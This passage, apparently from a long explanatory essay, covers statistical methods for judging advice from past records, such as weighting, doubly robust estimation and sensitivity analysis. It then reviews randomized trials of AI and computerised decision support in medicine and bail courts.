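where the sum runs over all n patients, x is the recorded situation, a the treatment given, y the outcome (1 for recovery), p the propensity, and π(a | x) the probability that the new policy would choose a.

The formula works because the propensities cancel. In situation x, treatment a turns up with probability p(a | x), and the weight multiplies it by π(a | x)/p(a | x), so it contributes exactly as often as it would under the new policy. In this case the estimates are

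A for everyone: (72/0.8 + 8/0.2) / 200 = 130/200 = 65%
B for everyone: (19/0.2 + 40/0.8) / 200 = 145/200 = 72.5%.

The *direct method* predicts outcomes instead of reweighting the recorded ones. An analyst fits a model m(x, a) of the outcome for each kind of patient x and treatment a, then averages its predictions for the treatments the new policy would choose. If the model uses the four recovery rates in the table, the estimate for giving everyone B is (95% + 50%)/2 = 72.5%, the same as before. With only four groups, the two methods must agree. Real records contain hundreds of measurements, so the analyst has to use simplified models for both the propensities and the predictions, and either model may be wrong.

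The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses the weights to correct the model's errors:

V = direct estimate + (1/n) Σ [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] (y − m(x, a)).

Suppose the model ignores severity and predicts 59% recovery on B for everyone. Among the 20 mild patients who received B, it expects 11.8 recoveries and there were 19. Among the 80 severe patients, it expects 47.2 and there were 40. The correction is

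(7.2/0.2 − 7.2/0.8) / 200 = (36 − 9) / 200 = 13.5 points,

which brings the estimate back to 72.5%. The correction also works in reverse. If the propensities are wrong but the predictions are right, the errors y − m(x, a) average out to zero in each group, so the wrong weights have nothing to multiply.

| Where the analyst accounts for severity | Weighting (A, B) | Direct method (A, B) | Doubly robust (A, B) |
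|---|---|---|---|
| Propensities and predictions | 65%, 72.5% | 65%, 72.5% | 65%, 72.5% |
| Propensities only | 65%, 72.5% | 80%, 59% | 65%, 72.5% |
| Predictions only | 80%, 59% | 65%, 72.5% | 65%, 72.5% |
| Neither | 80%, 59% | 80%, 59% | 80%, 59% |

The doubly robust method combines two models and works if either one is correct. It can't adjust for severity if severity wasn't recorded.

### From a better treatment to better advice

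The hospital now knows that B is 7.5 points better than A, but advice to use B is worth less than that, because half of the patients already receive B and the rest may not follow the advice. If a random half of the patients on A switch, 40 mild and 10 severe patients move to B. The mild patients gain 40 × 5% = 2 recoveries and the severe patients gain 10 × 10% = 1. Overall recovery rises from 69.5% to 71%, so the advice is worth 1.5 points, a fifth of the difference between the treatments.

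This is Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adherence model with θ = 0.5. The value of the advice is proportional to θ, and a record of treatments and outcomes contains no information about θ.

The calculation is simpler if the record includes the advice. The analyst can treat the advice as the action and use the probability that the adviser would give it as the propensity. The estimate then covers everyone who received the advice, including those who ignored it, so the analyst doesn't need to know θ. But the estimate applies only to people who respond to advice as those in the record did.

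Ma and colleagues' method learns from records of this kind, but they also show that an adviser who knows an upper limit on how often people disobey can rule out some recommendations before looking at any records. Suppose action A leads to a loss of 10 and action B to a loss of 2, all possible losses lie between 0 and 10, and at most 20% of people disobey. The average loss is then at least 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the adviser recommends A and at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 if the adviser recommends B, so the adviser can rule out A.

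Ma and colleagues assume that the adviser already knows the loss from each action, but in most advice the adviser is supposed to learn this from the records. They also assume that people's responses stayed the same while the records accumulated, which may not hold for a chatbot whose users are still learning how much to trust it.

### When few past cases match

All three estimators need overlap, meaning that past decision makers sometimes took each action under evaluation in comparable cases. If no severe patient had ever received A, the propensity would be zero and the weight undefined. The direct method would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that severe patients respond to A as mild ones do. Selective labels are a serious case of missing overlap, since nobody has outcomes for defendants whom every judge detains.

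Even when every action has some precedent, rare ones make the estimate noisy. Statisticians measure the damage by the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. Of the 100 patients who received B, 20 have a weight of 5 and 80 have a weight of 1.25, so the effective sample size is 200²/625 = 64. If doctors had given B to only 2 of the mild patients and to 98 of the severe ones, it would fall to about 8. The estimate for mild patients would then depend on two people.

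Successive decisions make the problem much worse, because the weights multiply. Suppose a new policy specifies each of ten decisions in a patient's care, and the doctors' choice matches the policy with probability one half each time. Only 1 history in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would match throughout. If all 94,458 stays in MIMIC-IV were like this, about 92 would remain. Johnson and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the database, the patient died in hospital in 11.6% of intensive-care stays. At a similar death rate, 92 stays would give a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 18%, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent policy from a harmful one.

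If the doctors' choice matched the new policy nine times in ten, about 35% of the histories, or 33,000 stays, would remain. Records are therefore useful for evaluating an adviser only if the adviser would change few decisions.

An analyst can avoid multiplying the weights by assuming that a patient's current measurements contain everything relevant about her past. He can then estimate the value of a long course of treatment from short pieces of different patients' histories, so no single patient's treatment has to match that course at every step. But the assumption fails if, for example, two patients have the same blood pressure today but one has been getting worse for a week.

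### Reasons missing from the record

Unmeasured confounding is harder to deal with than noise, because more data doesn't reduce it. In *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) describe a grocery chain that set 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores over 35 weeks, which gave a reliable measure of how strongly sales respond to price. They found that the price changes in typical supermarket records are not enough to recover the true responses. Shops don't change prices at random. If a shop cuts the price of charcoal before a sunny weekend, for example, its records will overstate how much the cut increased sales.

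Analysts can't test for a factor they didn't record, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Of the 100 patients who received A, 80 recovered. The record suggests that 86 of them would have recovered on B, if they had responded like patients of the same severity who received it. But doctors may have kept A for patients who they could see would tolerate B badly. If only 80 would have recovered on B, the advice to use B is worthless, and if fewer would have, it does harm.

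A sensitivity analysis turns this into a range. If the prediction of 86% could be off by up to 10 points either way, moving half of these patients to B would change overall recovery by between −1 and +4 points. Without any assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the 100 might have recovered on B, so the recovery rate if everyone got B would be between 29.5% and 79.5%.

The size of the allowance is a medical judgment, and the data can only suggest a scale for it. Leaving out severity would lower the prediction for these patients from 86% to 59%, an error of 27 points, so a hidden factor a quarter as important as severity could reverse the conclusion.

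*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) applies such bounds to algorithms that learn from selective labels. D'Amour explains how wide the bounds are when the analyst makes no assumption about the missing outcomes. If a wrongful refusal costs as much as a bad loan, the uncertainty in the difference between the officers' error rate and the AI system's is

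2 × P(officer refuses and system approves).

If the officer refuses and the system would approve the same 10% of all applicants, the uncertainty in the difference between their error rates is 20 percentage points. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid is a mistake by the officer, and approving one who would have defaulted is a mistake by the system, but nobody knows which of these applicants would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial of two arrangements in which humans make the decisions narrows the bounds, because some outcomes can be observed under each arrangement that can't be observed under the other.

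Their bounds hold only if the outcome depends on the decision and not on how the decision maker reached it. This assumption is reasonable for a loan or bail decision if the applicant or defendant doesn't know that an AI system was involved. It often fails when the advice goes to the person who has to carry out the decision. If two business owners each open a second branch, the one whose adviser explained how to hire a manager may do better. An analyst who had only the decisions would miss this part of the advice's value.

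### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment advice from records concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they don't know the best doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a reinforcement learning system on what doctors did and which patients survived. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* says the system analysed the records of 96,000 American patients.

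The system first calculated the average return of each treatment that doctors had used, on a scale from −100 to +100 based on survival at 90 days. It then used policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to treatments that look better, until the policy stops changing. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the resulting policy was, on average, reliably better than the doctors'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doses had matched the system's recommendations.

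The second result doesn't show that the advice is good, because it could arise even if the doses made no difference. Suppose 10% of stable patients and 50% of unstable ones die whatever dose they receive. Suppose also that doctors and the system usually agree about stable patients, who need little treatment, and usually disagree about unstable ones. Patients would then die less often when the doctor and the system agreed.

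| Patients | Dose matched | Deaths | Dose differed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stable | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 unstable | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 18 (18%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

The system's advice is worthless in this example, yet mortality is less than half as high among patients whose doses matched it as among the others. Off-policy evaluation can adjust for differences in the recorded measurements, but not for what a doctor notices at the bedside and doesn't write down. Successive decisions are also a problem for it, because doctors adjust the doses repeatedly.

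*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a critique of the study, argues that researchers have been able to work with relatively little oversight because medical machine learning is complex and its datasets are large. The critique examines the treatments the system would give individual patients, which is useful because a doctor can recognise a dangerous dose for a particular patient even when the average score looks excellent. After several such reviews, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published a more detailed account of their methods, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

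A more detailed account can clarify the method, but it can't supply the missing outcomes. The 2018 study showed that records can yield specific, testable advice about doses, but it didn't show that patients would live longer if their doctors followed that advice, or how often doctors would follow it.

### Advice in free text

The AI Clinician chose doses, which doctors had given many times before. A chatbot writes a new answer each time. If each token in a 300-token answer had a probability of 0.8, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁹. A developer evaluating a new chatbot from an old one's conversations will therefore find almost no answers that match word for word.

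Exact matches aren't strictly necessary, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text that another model wrote. The developer can therefore weight each old answer by the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. But this ratio is a product of one ratio per token, and small differences accumulate. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with standard deviation s, the share of the sample that remains effective after T tokens is about

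e^(−Ts²).

For 300 tokens and s = 0.1, meaning that the probabilities the two models assign to each token typically differ by about 10%, a thousand conversations have an effective sample size of about 50. For s = 0.2, the effective sample size is less than one.

The developer can recover some overlap by grouping answers by what they recommend. Answers to the mother of the feverish baby might fall into "go to hospital now", "call a doctor in the morning" and "treat at home". The old chatbot's chance of giving each recommendation is then an ordinary propensity. Ma and colleagues' method also requires a finite list of recommendations, so it would need the same kind of grouping.

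Sorting answers in this way assumes that wording doesn't matter within a category. Suppose 90% of mothers go to hospital after a short, clear instruction, but only 60% do when the same instruction is buried in a long answer. If 80% of the old chatbot's hospital answers were long, 66% of the mothers given those hospital answers will have gone. A new chatbot that always gave the short answer would get 90% of them to hospital, but the estimate would still be 66%. The developer could add categories for short answers, for tone and for the reasons given, but the more categories there are, the fewer past cases each one contains.

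Another option, the direct method, is to train a model to predict the outcome from the text of the question and answer. Such a model can learn, for example, that short answers work better, even if no answer appears twice in the record. But training a chatbot to maximise the predicted outcome will push it towards unusual answers, for which the predictions are least reliable. The doubly robust correction would expose these errors only if the record contained enough similar answers.

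Records of AI advice have one advantage over records of human advice because, as D'Amour points out, developers usually know exactly what information an AI system received. A doctor may recommend an operation because of something she noticed and never wrote down, but a chatbot's answer depends only on its input and on chance. If the developer saves the whole input and the probability of each recommendation, no hidden factor can influence both the advice and the outcome. Recommendations can then be compared without confounding, even if the users' own decisions are confounded.

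Past records can be used to estimate the value of different advice only if the chatbot sometimes gives different advice in the same situation. If it always recommends the same thing, its records contain no outcomes for the alternatives, however many conversations they cover. A developer could add variation by having the chatbot choose at random between two recommendations when they seem about equally good, and saving the probabilities. For example, if expanding now and waiting six months seem about equally good for a shop owner, the chatbot could recommend each with probability one half.

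The developer would still have to find out what the owner did and how her shop fared, because a chatbot's record normally ends with the conversation. The hospital databases, by contrast, contain the outcomes but not the advice. Estimating what advice is worth requires linking it to outcomes, and that requires the person's consent and a way to reach her later.

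## Randomized trials of decision support in medicine

Medical researchers routinely ask patients for consent and follow up with them after treatment, so they can link advice to outcomes. They can also remove confounding by randomly choosing which patients' doctors get the advice, which evens out differences in how ill the patients are, including unrecorded ones.

The intention-to-treat effect measures the adviser and its users together. If patients do no better, the advice may have been poor, or the doctors may have ignored good advice or already known it.

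### Randomizing doctors instead of patients

Most of these trials test clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians while they treat a patient. A trial is harder to interpret when the same doctor treats patients in both groups. If the software reminds her in the morning to check a feverish child for dehydration, she will probably remember to check the next one in the afternoon, when the software is switched off. Patients in the comparison group then also benefit from the advice, and the trial underestimates its effect.

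Researchers can avoid this by randomizing doctors and keeping each one in the same group throughout. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, reviewed 129 trials, and 88% of them assigned clinicians or groups of clinicians instead of patients. The drawback is that patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred patients of different doctors. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect,

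1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between the results of two patients of the same doctor. With 90 patients per doctor, a correlation of only 0.006 means that a trial needs about one and a half times as many patients. In 18 of the 113 trials that assigned clinicians or groups, the analysis ignored this, which makes chance results look more certain than they are.

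Randomizing patients is safer when the advice, such as a risk score, is specific to one patient, because the doctor learns little from it about the next patient.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether a language model could help them. The trial took place in and around Nairobi, in 16 clinics of a private network, Penda Health. The software, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read what the officer typed into a patient's record. It then showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the officer was free to ignore.

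The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the software and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family doctors judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had used the software.

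The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the language model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, so an odds ratio below 1 favours the software. The unadjusted figures give a ratio of 1.08, but the adjusted ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

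### How the two results fit together

The adjusted ratio takes account of which clinic each patient attended, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the software group but only 9% of the others. For the Pipeline clinic the figures were 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the software group could have more failures overall even if the software helped at every clinic. Two imaginary clinics show how:

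| Clinic | Failures with software | Failures without software |
|---|---|---|
| Failure common | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Failure rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The software cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic but looks worse overall, as treatment B did in the hospital records. The uneven spread of patients most likely explains the Kenyan figures. Differences between officers, which the analysis also allowed for, may have contributed.

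Randomization didn't prevent the imbalance because it makes groups similar only on average, and the researchers randomized 103 officers, not 9,691 patients. With six or seven officers per clinic, one clinic can easily end up by chance with mostly officers who have the software.

The adjusted estimate is the better of the two, but it doesn't show that the software works. Its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a much larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the software, but they aren't independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

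Even a small benefit could be worth having, because the language model cost only about $0.04 per patient. If it really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8 in computing fees. Hospital admissions and deaths would be more convincing outcomes, but only 31 patients had either, 14 with the software and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events, and they decided not to extend theirs. The results appeared in June 2026 but describe a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. The researchers expect newer models to do better.

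### Better notes and ignored warnings

The software had a clearer effect on the officers' records. Expert reviewers rated 2,000 of them, and with the software the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnoses, for notes and for treatment plans. But officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from copied text rather than a change in care.

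The trial found no clear difference in how appropriately officers prescribed antibiotics and antimalarial drugs, or in how they managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Average spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the model cost to run. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. A developer would therefore have recorded a success if they rewarded good notes, but no difference if they relied on patients' ratings.

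The reviewers also examined the advice behind 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. They judged 92% of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's response clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Of the 716 responses they did not consider justified, at least 484 came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice, since officers followed none of it in only 232 cases.

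*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier review, in which physicians examined 1,469 consultations from 2024 where officers at the same clinics had asked a previous version of the software for help. They found potentially harmful suggestions in 115 consultations, and in 67 of these (58%) the suggestion appeared at least partly in the final notes. Officers acted on good advice less often. They removed or reduced a risk in their original notes in 118 consultations, which the researchers put at 22% of the cases where the software gave beneficial advice. In 362 others, officers kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

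The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that officers preferred harmful advice. When the researchers checked the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were matters of judgment and most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. In a case like that, the harmful advice reached the final notes without changing anything, whereas good advice counted as a success only if the officer changed the plan. The review also had no comparison group, and a single reviewer had identified 10 of the 37 cases. Follow-up checks found no patient injured by the harmful suggestions.

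### A small gain in care, a smaller one in health

The Kenyan pattern of better process but little measurable benefit to patients is common. Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients and found that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from about 39% in the typical comparison group to about 45%. Only 30 trials reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, and the median improvement in those was 0.3 percentage points.

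The two figures are compatible. If the software gets the recommended treatment to 5.8 more patients in every hundred, and the treatment helps one in twenty of them reach the target, the gain is 5.8 × 0.05, or about 0.3 percentage points. An older review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, found a similar gap, with improvements in about half of the trials that measured care and 31% of those that measured patients' results.

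Clinicians often don't use the software. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found average usage of 34.2%, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist. Only 12.4% of the studies that otherwise qualified for their review had reported usage. In the other studies, a reader can't tell whether the advice was unhelpful or whether nobody read it.

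Results also varied widely around these averages. In the most successful quarter of the trials in Kwan and colleagues' review, recommended care rose by 10 to 62 percentage points. Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between trials.

### Advice about failing kidneys

Several teams have tested whether it helps to warn doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients to ordinary care or to an automatic alert. Their data deposit, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), describes six hospitals, four of them teaching hospitals. The NHS's summary of the trial reports that within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis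 or died, compared with 20.9% of those given ordinary care.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, Physician's Weekly reports that 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. The alerts had changed care only slightly, mainly through extra tests and better documentation, so it is hard to see how they could have caused so many deaths. A difference at two of the six hospitals is also more likely to be due to chance than a difference across all six. Still, a gap of 7 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and without randomization nobody would have known to look for it.

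An alert that only names a problem leaves the doctor to work out what to do. In a trial by Aklilu, Menez and colleagues (2024), *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a physician and a pharmacist wrote specific recommendations for each of 4,003 patients within an hour of the alert. A computer then randomized whether the patient's doctors would see them. Because the team wrote recommendations for every patient, the researchers could count how often doctors took the recommended actions without seeing the recommendations.

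| | Recommendations delivered | Recommendations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out within 24 hours | 33.8% | 24.3% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death | 19.8% | 18.4% |

Doctors carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they were sent, but the advice accounted for only 9.5 percentage points of that, the difference between the groups. They would have carried out nearly three-quarters of the recommendations they followed even without receiving them.

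The small difference in uptake limits what we can learn from the trial about the quality of the advice. The team made an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient, so delivering them led to about one extra action for every three patients. The 95% confidence interval for the outcome ran from 1.1 points better to 3.8 points worse. If the recommendations affected patients only through these extra actions, the trial rules out an average benefit of more than about 3 points per action, but not a smaller benefit or some harm.

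Other kidney trials have had similar results. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined an alert with a standard package of care for 2,208 patients. Doctors intervened more often, but patients did no better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, reviewed 13 studies and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, although patients' kidney injury was less likely to get worse. Alerts were also associated with more dialysis. This complicates trials that count dialysis as a bad outcome, because necessary dialysis prompted by an alert would count against the alert.

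### Warnings from electrocardiograms

The best evidence that AI advice can save lives comes from a randomized trial in Taiwan, which covered 15,965 hospital patients of 39 physicians. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used an AI system to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and estimate each patient's risk of dying. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the physician received the AI report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The death rate over the period was 17% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 1% to 30%).

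The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. These patients also received more intensive care when their physicians got the warning. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI had made reducing deaths its main goal.

It isn't clear how the warnings saved lives. About a tenth of hospital patients had a risk score above the alert threshold. If the whole reduction of 0.7 percentage points occurred among them, their death rate fell by about 7 points. Deaths from heart disease in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, less than a third of that drop, so most of the deaths prevented would have been from other causes. The physicians may have watched these patients more closely. Lin and colleagues accept that the mechanism needs more research.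 Several of them could profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

A similar system had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a 2025 trial of software that checked hospital patients for signs that their hearts were pumping weakly. Doctors who received the software's results ordered heart scans for 17.1% of patients, compared with 17.3% for doctors who did not, and about the same share of patients died in both groups. The results apparently did not change what doctors did, so the trial provides little evidence about whether acting on the software's warnings would have helped.

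### Trials that stop before the patient

Even a randomized trial may measure only what experts think of the advice. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each case, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists then compared the assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

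The specialists preferred the assessment made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one made without it in 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists using AMIE noticed that it had probably made up clinically significant information, such as an imaging finding that was not in the reports. In at least one case, AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned it.

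These results are encouraging for generalists who face rare diseases, but they have the limits of any expert rating. The specialists seem to have favoured AMIE's assessments partly because they were more comprehensive, which also raised scores in the rubric experiments. The patients had already received their care, so nobody's treatment changed. Only nine general cardiologists took part, so a few unusually good or bad users could have affected the result.

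In a different test of diagnostic reasoning, a language model hardly helped. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes 50 doctors who worked through standardised cases with or without one. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without.

### Why some trials succeed

The most plausible explanation is that advice helps patients when it tells doctors something they don't know and can act on effectively. Heart attacks are the clearest example, because doctors know to reopen a blocked artery quickly. In a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients, AI-read electrocardiograms cut the median time between arrival and this treatment from 96 to 82 minutes, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

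Doctors can do less about acute kidney injury. In a Chicago trial of 180 patients, a high machine-learning risk score triggered an in-person visit from a kidney specialist, so nobody could overlook the warning. The visits still didn't prevent a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, according to *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*, from ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation specialists. One of the investigators told Pharmacy Times (2026) that researchers still need to find out which medication changes help such patients. But the trial was small and could have missed a moderate benefit.

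Alerts that give a more specific instruction have done slightly better. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), alerts warned doctors when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse. Doctors stopped more of these drugs, but outcomes improved only in one subgroup, as The Hospitalist reported when the team first presented the results.

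The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from looking back at a handful of trials. The Taiwanese mortality result is a single success with a confidence interval that only just excludes no effect. Out of forty worthless alerts, about one would show a benefit that clear by chance. The effect was stronger among high-risk patients, a group the researchers had planned in advance to analyze. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but another hospital system should repeat the trial.

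Larger reviews haven't settled the question either. Kwan and colleagues found that decision support improved care by 4.8 points more when doctors had to give a reason for rejecting the advice, and by 4.4 points more when they could act on it within the software. Gains were also larger in children's medicine and where fewer patients had been receiving the recommended care, but accounting for those two factors left the variation between trials almost unchanged. Kwan describes putting such systems into practice as largely "a game of trial and error" in *What I have learned about clinical decision support systems over the past decade* (2020).

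These comparisons between trials can be confounded, even though each trial was randomized. Hospitals may demand a reason only when doctors reject the most important recommendations, which doctors would follow more often anyway. Or doctors may comply to avoid typing an explanation, which would raise the rate of recommended care without improving their judgment.

Researchers could test such features by giving the same advice in two forms, choosing the form at random within the same hospital. They could also copy the kidney team and generate advice for every patient but deliver it for only half of them. This is expensive when a physician and a pharmacist have to write every recommendation, but an AI system can do it for almost nothing. In the Kenyan trial, generating advice for the comparison group would have cost about $0.04 per patient and shown how many of the software's suggestions officers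 would have carried out without seeing them.

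## Randomized trials of advice in courts, business and private life

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, used a computer program to generate a recommendation for every person who came before the county's bail court, but showed it to the judge in only half of the cases, chosen at random.

### Advice to a bail judge

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge's choice between a signature bond, which lets an arrested person go free until trial without paying, and cash bail, which requires her to deposit money first. The program, called the Public Safety Assessment, is a fixed formula based on her age, criminal history and current charge. It scores her risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A second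 formula turns these scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

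The judge's decisions matched three-quarters of the recommendations she saw and 70% of those she didn't see, so uptake was only 5.6 percentage points. Seeing the recommendations led her to impose cash bail in some cases and not to impose it in others, so the share of people who got cash bail hardly changed.

### Measuring a change in errors without knowing the errors

More agreement is an improvement only if the judge made fewer mistakes. She can mistakenly give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court's records show the first kind of mistake but never the second, which is the selective labels problem again.

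Random assignment gets round this, as it did for the loan officers. In each group,

correct signature bonds + unnecessary cash bail = people who would stay out of trouble.

The total on the right should be about the same in both groups, so if the recommendation adds 5 correct signature bonds, it must remove 5 unnecessary cash bails. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
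|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 180 | 165 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 570 | 575 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |
| Unnecessary cash bail if 700 would stay out of trouble | 130 | 125 |
| Unnecessary cash bail if 800 would stay out of trouble | 230 | 225 |

The court can observe only the first three rows. The last two give very different error rates, but the recommendation prevents 5 unnecessary cash bails either way. It also prevents 15 signature bonds that would have led to a crime, so the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 people.

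Not everyone thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. If ℓ is the harm of an unnecessary cash bail relative to that of a signature bond that leads to a crime, the general result is

change in harm = change in bonds followed by crime − ℓ × change in correct bonds.

Both changes on the right are observable.

As with the loans, the recommendation must affect people's behaviour only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this condition would fail if the judge told the arrested person about the recommendation and hearing it changed that person's behaviour.

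Griffin and colleagues give details that suggest other ways it could fail. The lawyers on both sides also saw the recommendation, and the recommendation covered how closely to supervise the person as well as bail. Suppose the judge makes the same bail decisions in both groups, but supervises people more closely when she sees the recommendation, and this prevents 10 crimes. The records would show 10 fewer bonds followed by crime and 10 more correct bonds. The formula would count 20 fewer mistakes about bail, even though her bail decisions hadn't changed.

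The method also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't influence the judge in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but the same judge decided cases in both groups and could have learned from the program over time.

Showing the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. Because the trial was unfinished, Ben-Michael and colleagues call their analysis an illustration of the method, but they describe the estimates as relatively precise. The best rule they found would have shown the recommendation only in a small group of high-risk cases and lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

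The trial never let the program decide on its own, so the data give only a range for how well it would have done. Even so, the program would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, an open language model that got the same facts. The judge did better than the program if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a bond followed by a crime. At lower weights, the data don't show which did better. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges in their study did worse than an algorithm when overruling it. They studied a different algorithm with different methods, so there may be no general answer about whether judges should defer.

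### A decision with little effect on the outcome

The recommendations changed some bond decisions, but the final results were no better. Among people with a crime-risk score of 5, the recommendation cut the share who got a signature bond from 58% to 45%. Across all risk scores, 28% of people in the group with recommendations committed a new crime while their cases were pending, compared with 27% of the others. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

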